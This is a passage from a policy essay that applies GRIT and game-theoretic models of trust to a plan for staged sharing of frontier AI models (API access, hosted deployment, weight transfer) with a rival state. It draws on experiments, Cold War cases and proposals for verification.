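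In one version each player received ten coins per round and decided how many to entrust to the partner. Each then decided whether to return the partner's coins. Returned coins doubled in value, while a player who kept them got them at face value. If a player entrusts *n* coins and the partner entrusts *m*, the player's earnings in that round are:

- 10 + *n* if both return the coins
- 10 + *n* + *m* if only the partner returns them
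- 10 − *n* + *m* if neither does
- 10 − *n* if only the player does

A player gains *m* by keeping the coins, whatever the partner does. The temptation to cheat is therefore as large as the trust the partner has shown, and a player can limit that temptation by starting with a coin or two.

Ninety-eight Japanese participants played this version with a fixed partner for 36 rounds. Another 52 played a version in which a computer set the number of coins at random. The first group returned the coins 76% of the time and the second 66%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a repeat of the experiment with 60 Americans, the gap was much larger, 90% against 58%. The benefit depended on keeping the same partner. When Americans could choose how much to entrust but met a new partner each round, they returned the coins only 53% of the time.

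The most profitable strategy, used by 25 players, earned an average of 651 yen. These players always returned what they received but entrusted only a few coins at first, then more if the partner proved honest and fewer if not. Yamagishi and colleagues regard this as a small-scale version of GRIT. Eleven others applied tit for tat to both decisions, so they also kept a partner's coins after the partner had kept theirs. They averaged 477 yen. However, players were not randomly assigned to strategies. The experimenters had also paired people according to how cooperative they had been in 24 earlier rounds, so cooperative players tended to meet each other. Some of the 174-yen difference may therefore reflect better partners rather than a better strategy.

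An earlier study in the series is more worrying for staged sharing. The experimenters asked participants beforehand whether most people are honest and trustworthy, then paired trusting people with each other and distrustful people with each other, without telling them. In each round, players could raise or lower their own stakes by a tenth of the starting level. Among trusting pairs, this freedom raised cooperation from 45% to 82% over 48 rounds. Among distrustful pairs, it made no real difference (49% with the freedom and 53% without). Each group had only 20 people, so the result is fragile. But two governments that suspect each other of seeking a decisive advantage resemble the distrustful pairs more than the trusting ones.

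Players cooperated most when the steps were very small. In another version, they could entrust as little as five yen at a time, wait for it to come back, and entrust it again. Over 22 minutes they entrusted 99% of their money and returned it 95% of the time. Yamagishi and colleagues explain that players hardly needed to trust each other, because nobody would ruin a profitable relationship for five yen. When the experimenters charged a fee of five yen per transaction, players made fewer, larger transactions and returned 87% of the money, compared with 93% without the fee. All participants played with the fee first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

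API access resembles the five-yen transactions, since the leader can supply answers by the day and stop at any time. Model weights can't be handed over in such small steps, because even if the leader split the file into a hundred pieces, the first ninety-nine would be worth little without the last. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, describes the problem more generally, saying that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who was reliable over small matters will stay reliable when the stakes and the temptation are higher.

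The experiments also share limits that better design would not remove. The samples are small, most of the players were students, and the best earners in the coin game made the equivalent of about six US dollars. In one session, the experimenters brought in graduate students who knew such games well and encouraged them to exploit the others. Players still returned the money about four times in five, but this is reassuring only about people playing for small sums. None of the players could use what they had taken to become permanently stronger than their partner, as a rival that misused a frontier model might be able to do. The players also had no allies to reassure and no opposition party accusing them of weakness.

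### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963

Osgood thought most real examples of GRIT were isolated episodes. One was the staged withdrawal of American and Soviet tanks that had faced each other at close range during the 1961 Berlin crisis. He made an exception for what the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called "the Kennedy experiment", which lasted from June to November 1963.

On 10 June, in a speech at American University, Kennedy praised Soviet achievements and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. On 15 June, Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. By 20 June, negotiators had agreed on the "hotline" between the two capitals. On 5 August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Osgood judged that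 each side had answered most of the other's moves, roughly in proportion, and that public attitudes had warmed in both countries.

It is less clear whether Kennedy was following a plan. Bunn writes that he was familiar with Osgood's book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he himself had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, in one case as the gift of a man from Ann Arbor, though this doesn't show that Kennedy read it. His example is still relevant to staged sharing, because moves can have the effects Osgood predicted even if the person making them has never heard of him. But if Kennedy had no plan, his success is little evidence that a government can design such a sequence in advance and stick to it.

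The five-day interval is also misleading because Kennedy was at least partly answering Khrushchev. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) quotes a letter that Khrushchev had sent Kennedy months earlier, saying it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all". In April 1963 the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who had been carrying messages between the two leaders, visited Khrushchev and reported that Khrushchev was frustrated by Kennedy's lukewarm response. American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech* says Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech of this kind and supplied a draft. Kennedy therefore had good reason to expect a favourable reply, which a leader offering AI models to a suspicious rival might not have.

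Factors other than GRIT could also explain the thaw. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. By the summer of 1963, the Soviet leadership was quarrelling openly with China and had reason to want calm in the West. The first moves also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and missiles were replacing bombers in many roles. The treaty still allowed underground testing, which both countries continued.

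Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 critique, credits unilateral pressure with some part in both the hotline and the test ban. He objected that advocates of such initiatives treated the Cold War as a matter of attitudes when it was a conflict of national interests. He added that many people, including workers in arms factories, had a stake in the conflict and might find a campaign of conciliation more alarming than the arms race. On this view, the 1963 initiatives worked because both governments already wanted a test ban, and similar gestures would fail where their interests clashed. The evidence from 1963 cannot rule that out, because we can't know what would have happened without the speech. Still, I would be reading too much into the dates if I concluded that the speech was irrelevant, since Khrushchev had wanted a test ban for months and the agreement came only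 after Kennedy's public move.

By autumn the process had stalled. In Etzioni's account, its success had made Washington uncomfortable. The Soviet government began to offer its own initiatives, so the Americans had to reciprocate or spoil the mood. Allies objected, especially West Germany, and an election year was approaching. Then, on 22 November, Kennedy was assassinated. Bunn thinks Etzioni's account ends too early because it misses further initiatives under President Johnson. He counts reciprocal cuts in military budgets, production of nuclear weapons material and troops in Central Europe among the period's results.

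A leading state that shared AI with a rival could run into the same trouble. Its allies would ask why the rival was getting access to models they had expected to be reserved for friendly states. And once the rival had reciprocated generously for a few steps, refusing to take the next one would look like bad faith, even if that step was sharing the model weights.

### Gorbachev, 1985 to 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev tested Osgood's ninth rule, on persistence, more severely than Kennedy had. In August 1985, five months after taking power, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and Soviet tests resumed only in February 1987, about eighteen months after the halt began. The initiative failed if judged by whether the United States responded in kind.

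Gorbachev's later announcement of troop cuts worked better. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The cuts were large, public and easy for Western intelligence to check. On 29 May 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that both sides reduce their forces in Europe to equal levels, which would require some American withdrawals. A treaty limiting conventional forces followed in November 1990.

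The unilateral moves may not have caused the breakthroughs. Richard Bitzinger raised this doubt in the subtitle of his 1994 article *Gorbachev and GRIT*, asking whether arms control had succeeded because of unilateral actions or in spite of them. The December 1987 agreement to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, for example, came out of negotiations in which Moscow accepted something close to a 1981 American proposal and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. These concessions may explain the treaty better than the earlier test halt does. Supporters of Reagan credit American military pressure, and others point to the state of the Soviet economy, which gave Gorbachev reason to cut his forces whatever Washington did.

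A defender of GRIT could reply that Gorbachev's test halt, though unreciprocated, helped convince Western publics that he was sincere and so made later agreements easier. That is plausible but hard to test. It would also mean that GRIT works slowly, since nearly four years passed between the start of the test halt and Bush's proposal, and for much of that time the side taking the initiative saw few results.

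### Bush and Gorbachev, 1991

The fastest large exchange came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later, on 5 October, Gorbachev announced broadly matching measures and added some of his own, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Neither government waited for a treaty. Bidgood counts both Bush and Kennedy as presidents who used GRIT.

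The exchange followed several of Osgood's rules closely. Bush announced his measures in public, invited a response without making his own main cuts depend on it, and kept ample nuclear forces in reserve. But he began with sweeping cuts rather than small steps, which years of improving relations had made possible. The episode is therefore better evidence of how fast two governments can move once they have some trust than of how to create that trust.

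Both leaders also had an urgent common interest in getting thousands of scattered nuclear weapons under secure control, because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, which left many short-range weapons with little military purpose. Horowitz's point about interests applies here at least as well as it does to 1963. The speed also had a drawback, because the two sides agreed on no system of inspection and Western governments later had trouble establishing how fully Russia had carried out the Soviet promises.

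In all three periods, governments mainly took steps of restraint, such as stopping tests, halting production, withdrawing troops or destroying their own warheads. If the other side had cheated, the side that moved first would have been somewhat weaker, but it would not have armed its opponent. In staged sharing, the leader would give the rival a new capability. The cases therefore offer some support for announced, reciprocal steps in general, but very little for the last step, sharing model weights.

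### What the statistics add

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the initiatives that drew a response. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tried to avoid this problem in their 1990 book *Three-Way Street*. They used decades of records of how the United States, the Soviet Union and China acted toward one another, coded from news reports and scored from hostile to cooperative, to estimate how one government's conduct changed after another's.

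They found that governments did tend to respond in kind. GRIT needs at least this, since no series of gestures could have worked if Washington and Moscow had ignored each other's behaviour. They also found that each government strongly tended to go on treating the others as it had before. This inertia supports Osgood's ninth rule, since one gesture is unlikely to shift an established policy, but it also means that a campaign may need time.

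Reciprocity in this sense includes answering hostility with hostility, so a leader that offered API access one month and imposed new sanctions the next should expect the rival to respond to both. The events in such records are mostly statements, visits, protests and agreements, and the average response to them can't predict what a government would do with a single, exceptionally valuable gift. A government that reliably returns friendly visits may still use a model's weights for whatever it likes.

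## When does good behaviour at a small step show that a rival can be trusted?

A clean record after a year of API access would be weak evidence of the intentions of the antibiotic laboratory's government, because a government that planned to misuse the weights would also want to keep the record clean. The evidence would be stronger if such a government were much less likely than a well-meaning one to behave well during that year.

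Political scientists who study this problem usually follow Andrew Kydd in defining trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. Below, a rival is trustworthy if it has that preference and hostile if it does not. Real governments may not have a single, stable preference, since ministries disagree and leaders change, but this simple version is enough to show the difficulty.

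### What a clean record is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is trustworthy, as the leader sees it beforehand, and *b* the chance that a hostile rival behaves well at the step in question. Assume that a trustworthy rival always behaves well. After seeing good behaviour, the leader should put its trust at:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose there are 100 possible rivals, half of them trustworthy, and all 50 trustworthy ones behave well. If *b* is 0.5, 25 of the 50 hostile ones also behave well. Of the 75 that behave well, 50 are trustworthy, so seeing good behaviour raises the leader's trust from 50% to 67%.

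| Chance that a hostile rival behaves well (*b*) | Trust after good behaviour, starting from 0.5 | Trust after good behaviour, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The leader learns nothing from good behaviour if a hostile rival would certainly have behaved well too, and a ten-year record is then no better than a one-year record. A suspicious leader also needs much stronger evidence than a trusting one. To raise its probability that the rival can be trusted from 0.2 to 0.9, it needs a step at which a hostile rival would behave well less than 3% of the time.

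### Gestures that a hostile state would not make

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can overcome mutual distrust if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A gesture that both kinds of state would make equally readily is not evidence that a state is trustworthy.

His model, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains clearly, has two rounds. In each, two states simultaneously decide whether to cooperate. Each state knows whether it is hostile, but not whether the other is. Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but only a hostile state does better by cheating a cooperative partner than by cooperating with it. The stakes can differ between rounds.

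If the first round matters very little, a hostile state will cooperate to gain trust and then cheat in the second. If the first round matters too much, even a trustworthy state is afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes is a range of stakes at which a trustworthy state takes the risk and a hostile one prefers to cheat straight away, so cooperation is good evidence that a state can be trusted. Kydd argued that such a range always exists, however low the initial trust, because a hostile state that cooperates gives up everything a trustworthy one does, and also the chance to cheat. The first round has to be smaller when there is less trust.

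API access fits Kydd's model badly. In the model, both states take a risk when they cooperate, whereas a rival that keeps to the terms of an API account risks little beyond showing a foreign company its research. Its good behaviour can be informative only if it is giving up something it wants, and a hostile rival may not be giving up anything. Anthropic says Chinese developers have already distilled its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A hostile government could tell its developers to continue doing that while keeping the laboratory's official account within the terms.

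Many people who want calmer relations between the United States and China nevertheless favour low-cost first steps. *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025) recommends that each government begin with modest-cost unilateral actions, many of which need little more than a statement by its leader. It rates an agreement on military uses of AI as a high-cost step for Washington. Its low-cost steps, such as clearer rules for encounters at sea, may well prevent accidents, which is reason enough to take them. But "cost" in Freeman's tables mostly means political trouble for the government that acts, whereas Kydd's model depends on how much more a step would cost a hostile government than a trustworthy one, and a statement costs both about the same.

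### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all students, who played it as a game for small sums. The computer made each player trustworthy or hostile by changing the payoffs. In the second round, for example, a trustworthy player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and 67 cents from cheating a cooperator, while a hostile player earned 67 cents from mutual cooperation and $1 from cheating. Players knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth from a fifth to twice as much as the second.

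As Kydd predicted, cooperation was better evidence of trustworthiness when the first round was worth more. When it was worth a fifth as much as the second, trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves, not much more than their share of the players. When it was worth twice as much as the second, they made nearly 85%. Players also drew stronger conclusions from cooperation when more was at stake, so they understood at least roughly how much it revealed.

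However, reassurance worked much less often than it should have. Pairs in which both players were trustworthy cooperated in the second round only a little over 40% of the time, even at the stakes that worked best. With the highest initial trust, the figure peaked at 54%. When initial trust was low, such pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at middling stakes, although in theory some level of stakes should have worked. When trustworthy players would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, 43% of them refused. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

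A leader that chose exactly the right size for its first step might therefore still fail to convince a well-meaning rival, or be too suspicious to notice that the rival meant well. Yoder and Haynes point out that officials may reason more carefully than students do, but officials may also have more to fear.

### Starting small

Economists have studied this problem using partnerships in which the stakes grow. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner before moving on to a new one, for 1,100 pairings in all. In each round, a player could keep some points or give the partner three times as many. The two rounds together were always worth the same amount, but the experimenters varied how much of that amount was at stake in the second round.

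When 90% of the stakes were in the second round, 78% of players cooperated in the first round and 8% in the second. With equal stakes, the figures were 42% and 14%. In 232 games with stakes in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round, but both cooperated again in only 26 of them. So a small first step produces plenty of good behaviour, but that behaviour predicts almost nothing about a next step nine times as large.

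Pairs of players earned the most with a moderately small start, when the second round was worth one and a half to two times the first. In a follow-up study, *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), players proposed how to split the stakes between the two rounds. In the 20-round sessions, 36% of players favoured a small start in the early rounds and 54% in the last ones. Later in those sessions, pairs with a fairly even split earned about 19% more when a player had proposed it than when a computer had drawn it at random. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that people learn something about a partner from the stakes the partner asks for. States may learn about a rival in the same way. A rival that asked for a modest second step would look different from one that demanded the model weights at once, at least until hostile governments learned to make modest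 requests too.

Other experiments have also found benefits from starting with low stakes. The extended abstract of *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports that a player who has to rely on another earns more if the stakes start low than if they are equal throughout. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which people who knew little about each other's incentives built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

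Theory also gives some reason for optimism. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson studied long partnerships in which two people who are unsure of each other set the stakes over time. He found that good partners can always reach cooperation by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, applies the idea to arms-reduction agreements, which countries reach in phases. Low early stakes may tempt a partner that would never cooperate in the long run to cheat while cheating does little damage.

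In Hua and Watson's model, a manager decides how much responsibility to give a worker who may be planning a betrayal. If the manager raises the stakes quickly, a bad worker behaves well and waits for the larger prize. The manager therefore can't both expose bad workers at low stakes and move quickly to cooperating with good ones at high stakes. Bad workers also differ in patience, and the greediest betray first, so a year of good behaviour rules out some dangerous types but not the more patient ones.

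Good behaviour at a small step is weaker evidence of trustworthiness when the parties can revise the plan. Watson found that trustworthy partners can be told apart from cheats quickly in the best arrangements the partners could commit to, but not in the outcome he selected in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), where they can reopen the plan. A likely reason is that after some good behaviour, the side in charge wants to move ahead of schedule, and a patient cheat can anticipate this. Governments often revise their plans. A president who wanted a summit to succeed might well offer hosted deployment a year early, which would reward a hostile rival for waiting.

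### A worked example

To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose that abusing its access, for instance for weapons work, is worth 1 to a hostile rival at the API step, 10 at the hosted step and 100 once it has the weights. Suppose also that the leader notices any abuse at the first two steps and ends all sharing, so the rival can abuse its access at only one step.

If the hostile rival thinks good behaviour gives it a 50% chance of getting the weights, which are worth 100 to it, waiting is worth 50. Abuse is worth only 1 at the API step and 10 at the next, so the rival waits at both. That makes *b* equal to 1, and the leader's trust does not rise. The rival would reveal its hostility at the API step only if it thought its chance of getting the weights was below 1%.

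The rival's expectation depends on what the leader plans to do. Say the leader starts with trust of 0.5 and will hand over the weights only if trust reaches 0.9. If the leader always handed over the weights after good behaviour at the hosted site, a hostile rival would always behave well until it had them. Trust would stay at 0.5, so handing them over would be a mistake. If the leader never handed over the weights, a hostile rival would abuse the hosted site immediately. Good behaviour there would then prove that a rival was trustworthy, and the leader would want to hand over the weights.

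The only stable outcome lies somewhere between these policies, with both sides partly unpredictable. Game theorists call it a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Two conditions determine where it lies:

1. Good behaviour has to raise trust to exactly 0.9. Out of 100 possible rivals, all 50 trustworthy ones behave well, so between five and six of the 50 hostile ones can do so as well. That makes *b* about 0.11.
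2. A hostile rival has to be equally happy to wait or to strike, since otherwise it would always do one or the other. Striking at the hosted step is worth 10. Waiting is worth 10 only if the chance of receiving weights worth 100 is 10%.

The leader therefore gives the weights to only one in ten of the rivals that behave well, even though nine in ten of those rivals are trustworthy. If it shared the weights more often, hostile rivals would improve their behaviour to get them, and good behaviour would no longer show that a rival can be trusted.

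No government would announce that it would reject nine out of ten well-behaved partners at random, but politics might unintentionally have a similar effect. If Beijing thought the next American administration would probably cancel the plan, a hostile Chinese government would have less reason to be patient. A trustworthy one would also have less reason to take part, and it would see each refusal as bad faith.

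### Would the leader open the hosted step at all?

So far the example has assumed that the leader opens the hosted site to every rival that behaved well over the API. A hostile rival can then count on getting 10 at the hosted site, so it will not give that up for 1 at the API step. The leader therefore learns nothing from the API step, and its trust is still 0.5 when the hosted step begins.

At that point the leader faces a 50% chance that the rival is hostile and, if it is, an 89% chance of abuse, so the overall chance of abuse at the hosted site is 44%. The prospect of a later weight transfer doesn't offset this risk, because at trust of exactly 0.9 the leader gains nothing on average by handing over the weights. The hosted step is therefore worth its risk only if the leader's loss from abuse there would be no more than about one and a quarter times its gain from good behaviour.

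A hosted site could conceivably require less trust than the weights if the provider runs it in a third country, where the leader can pull out quickly. That is hard to believe of a site that the rival runs, where abuse could include extracting the weights. A leader that needs trust of 0.9 before handing over weights must think that the harm from abuse would be nine times the benefit from good use. If it expects the same ratio for the hosted site, it should refuse to open the site while its trust is below 0.9.

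The leader could try to use the API step to screen out some hostile rivals. If it again weighs abuse of the hosted site nine to one against good behaviour there, it would need trust of 0.81 before opening the site. Good behaviour over the API would raise trust from 0.5 to 0.81 if hostile rivals behaved well at that step only 23% of the time. But they will risk abuse there only if waiting is worth no more than 1 to them. Since the hosted site is worth 10 to them, the leader would have to open it to just one in ten well-behaved rivals. It would then give the weights to one in ten of those, so even a perfectly trustworthy rival would have only a 1% chance of getting them.

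Adding intermediate steps would not by itself make good behaviour better evidence that a rival can be trusted. However many steps there are, a hostile rival will reveal itself early only if the early abuse is worth at least as much to it as the chance of getting the weights by behaving well. If abusing the API is worth 1 and the weights are worth 100, good behaviour at the API step is informative only if that chance is at most 1%.

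The example leaves out some factors that would change the figures. Even a hostile rival benefits from ordinary use of the model, which gives it another reason to wait. But some hostile governments are impatient or badly organised, and an agency that cannot resist an easy theft may expose its government's plans. The leader would be lucky to face such a rival and should not base its policy on that chance.

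### Early and late betrayal

The leader must also decide what to do if the rival misbehaves. In the worked example, the leader ends all sharing after one offence, but in practice an apparent offence might be the work of one rogue laboratory, or a false alarm.

In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008), 138 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed partner. Depending on the student's group, the partner cheated in rounds 1 and 2, rounds 6 and 7, rounds 11 and 12, or not at all. After cheating, it cooperated for 30 rounds in a row. The experimenters announced the last ten of these as the final rounds. In those ten, students cooperated 69% of the time if the partner had cheated at the very start, 92% if it had cheated in rounds 11 and 12, and 88% if it had never cheated. A second experiment with 108 students found a similar pattern, with 61%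 cooperation after immediate cheating and more than 80% in every other condition.

This matters for both sides, because the rival will be judging the leader too. If an American provider wrongly closed the laboratory's account in its first month, or the laboratory discovered that someone had tampered with the answers it received, years of good service might not make up for it.

Psychologists disagree about how general the effect is. Lount and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bottom and others in which people took later betrayals harder. *When Trust Backfires* (Vogt, Watabe and Komiya, 2014) may partly explain why. It compared people with high and low initial trust, including Americans and Japanese. Those with low trust put up with early betrayals more readily, apparently because they expected a new partner to be cautious, but they were less forgiving of a betrayal once the relationship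 was established. Those with high trust showed the opposite pattern. Washington and Beijing start with very little trust, so an early violation might do less harm than we would expect from Lount's figures, and a violation at the hosted step might do more.

Neither study shows that forgiveness is wise. After its betrayal, Lount's partner cooperated for the rest of the game whatever the player did, so the player could forgive it without risking a second betrayal. A leader that overlooked distillation in the first months would give a hostile rival less reason to avoid early abuse. The leader could still treat offences differently, for example by closing one laboratory's account over a minor breach and ending the whole programme only over a breach that required the rival government's approval.

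In the last round, even Lount's players whose partner had never cheated cooperated only 62% of the time, well below their average for the last ten rounds. Across the two experiments, players who had been betrayed cooperated less in that final round than players who had not. Lount and colleagues conclude that the earlier cooperation may have rested more on what the players expected to gain than on trust.

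### When nothing is left to withhold

Transferring the weights is the last step in staged sharing. Before then, the leader can punish abuse by refusing the next step. Afterwards there is no next step to refuse, so a hostile rival has no reason to hold back. If the leader foresees this and decides not to transfer the weights, hosted deployment becomes the last step, and the same reasoning applies to it and then to API access. The argument therefore implies that the leader should never start sharing.

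People rarely behave this way in experiments, and in theory they need not if they are unsure about each other. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested an explanation that the economist David Kreps and others published in 1982. If others believe a player might cooperate by nature, even a selfish player has reason to cooperate early on to keep that reputation. Andreoni and Miller found that this predicted behaviour well. It explains why a sequence can get started, but it gives the leader little reassurance, since the selfish player is only postponing the betrayal.

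Weight transfer need not be the last step. AI developers keep producing new models, and a rival that misused one set of weights could lose access to the next. In Hua and Watson's model, with the stakes held constant, cooperation can last indefinitely if the one-off gain from betrayal is no greater than the value of all the cooperation it would end. Suppose the rival values each year's benefits at 80% of the previous year's. A stream of new models worth 20 a year to it is then worth 100, just enough to offset the 100 it could gain by abusing the weights. If new models are worth only 10 a year, the stream is worth 50, so the rival cheats.

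Under these conditions the rival only has to value the future enough, which is much easier to hope for than friendliness. Experiments offer some support for this. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports that people playing games with no fixed end learn to cooperate when the rewards for cooperating are high and the future matters enough, although it had to matter more than the standard theory requires.

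The reply has weaknesses when applied to AI. The leader can withhold the next model only if it finds out about the abuse, and a rival with its own copy of the weights can use them in private. If the leader would discover only half of all abuse, future models would have to be worth about twice as much to the rival to deter it. Future models also become less valuable to the rival as its own models improve, so its good behaviour might last only as long as the leader stays ahead. The rival must also believe that the leader will keep delivering models for years and under different governments.

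Better models also give a rival more to gain by cheating. In Hua and Watson's equilibrium, the stakes rise to a maximum and stay there, so a player who plans to cheat eventually has nothing bigger to wait for. Nobody knows where that maximum is for AI. A hostile rival might behave well for a decade to keep getting new models, because each would be more useful to it than the last. The leader would learn nothing about the rival's intentions, but it would have had ten years of good behaviour, which is most of what the leader wanted. The danger would come when progress slowed or the rival decided it had enough capability.

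### What would make the early steps more informative

Most of the changes work by giving a hostile rival less reason to wait. For example, the leader could offer the weights of a less capable model. If abusing that model were worth 15 to a hostile rival instead of 100, the leader could give it to two in three rivals that behaved well at the hosted site, compared with one in ten before. The leader would probably also accept a trust level below 0.9, because the model could do less harm. But the rival might not think the smaller reward was worth years of inspection.

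Delaying the release of the weights has a similar effect. If they lose half their value to the rival for each year it waits, weights worth 100 today are worth 12.5 in three years. Abusing the hosted site for a gain of 10 now becomes much more attractive, so a government that holds back is giving better evidence of its intentions. The leader would have to keep to the timetable even when things were going well, because a hostile rival that expected it to release the weights early would wait for them. But three years is a long time in AI, and a trustworthy rival would also lose by the delay.

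The leader could also raise the early stakes, for example by giving the rival API access to a more capable model. A hostile rival would then give up more by behaving well. This is Kydd's remedy, and it requires the leader to take a larger risk to learn about the rival. The leader would learn little while covert accounts remained easy to open, because a hostile rival could use them to take what it wanted. Closing them would therefore protect the models and make good conduct on the official accounts more informative.

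Good behaviour can show that a rival is trustworthy only if the leader detects enough of the abuse. In the worked example, the leader saw all the abuse at the first two steps. If it caught only half, even a rival that always cheated would look clean half the time, and a clean record would raise trust from 0.5 to no more than 0.67. To reach 0.9 after one period, the leader would have to catch at least eight cheats in nine. With a detection rate of one half, it could still reach 0.9 after four clean periods, assuming that a hostile rival cheated in all of them. But a hostile rival that knows it will be caught is more likely to wait, so the leader must also make the prize smaller or delay it.

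Finally, the leader could ask for conduct that would be hard for a hostile government but not for a trustworthy one. Avoiding misuse of an account is a poor test because it is easy for both. A better test would be letting foreign inspectors into the data centres where the rival trains its own most capable models, since a government with a secret military programme there would have much more to lose.

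## What could the rival give in return, and would it want the offer?

The leader would learn a good deal if the rival let foreign inspectors into the data centres where it trains its best models, but the rival might think that too much to give in return for an API account. Osgood's seventh rule leaves the choice of response to the rival. The leader still needs to know how much each likely response would demand of the rival and whether anyone could check it. The table lists seven responses, roughly from the least to the most demanding. No published plan seems to match them to the steps of staged sharing, so the last column is a rough judgement.

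| Concession | Main cost to the rival | How the leader could check it | Readiness of the method | Step it might match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Shows where its systems fail | Compare them with its own intelligence | Now, though omissions are hard to spot | API access |
| Exchange of safety tests | Some tests teach people how to draw out dangerous abilities | Repeat the tests | Now, for published models | API access |
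| An end to theft and distillation | Loses a cheap source of skills | Providers' records of accounts and traffic | Partly now for distillation; poor for theft | API access |
| Access to unreleased models | Shows how far its developers have got | Test them at a jointly secured site | Needs a site that nobody has built | Hosted deployment |
| Declared data centres | Shows where its chips are | Satellites, sales records, power use | Now, for large sites | Hosted deployment |
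| Inspections | Exposes secrets to foreign staff | Visits and interviews | Basic visits now; the most thorough kind not yet | Before weight transfer |
| Limits on large training runs | Slows its progress | Devices that monitor chips, networks and power | Months to several years | Before weight transfer |

### Reports and tests

Incident reports would be the easiest place to start. The two governments are already setting up a channel for serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Beijing would give up almost nothing by agreeing on what counts as an incident. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* says safety institutes should share such definitions by default, but should keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies for trusted partners, because the reports could reveal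 weak points to a thief. A rival would presumably withhold more.

The leader could often confirm that a rival's report was true, but would struggle to find out what it left out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites the World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease, which governments have failed to follow consistently during major health emergencies.

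Sometimes the rival's own government may not know about an incident. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

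The two sides could exchange general standards for safety tests, such as which models to test and how to read the results, at little risk. Detailed methods are more sensitive, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to draw out that ability, and anyone who obtains the method can do the same. The leader can check the rival's reported results by repeating the tests on models whose weights the rival's developers have published, but not on models the rival has kept to itself.

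### Access to unreleased models

Chinese developers publish many of their models, so American testers can already examine them without asking. The rival would be offering something new if it gave access before release. That would give the leader time to warn of a dangerous ability before the weights spread, and would show the leader how far behind the rival was.

The rival would not want to send its weights to an American laboratory, and the leader would not want to reveal its test questions, since the rival could train a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides build, guard and monitor. Enclaves there could run the leader's tests on the rival's model and release only the results. They write that construction could plausibly begin at once, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. The rival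 could also submit its second-best model as its best, and testing that model would not reveal the deception.

### An end to theft and distillation

A public promise by Beijing to stop distillation would sound like a confession. Xiao recounts that when Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over the distillation charges, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Beijing could more easily close down the resellers who give Chinese users access to American models, since it could do so without admitting anything. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, says Chinese authorities have implicitly tolerated such access. American providers should see the effect of a crackdown in their own traffic, so checking this concession would require no inspectors or new technology.

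However, closing the resellers might reveal little about Beijing's intentions. MacCarthy reported in July that the authorities had begun telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models, on the grounds that security flaws let the United States watch what users do. Even a hostile government with that worry would close the resellers to protect itself. The leader would still benefit from less distillation, but it should not trust Beijing much more as a result.

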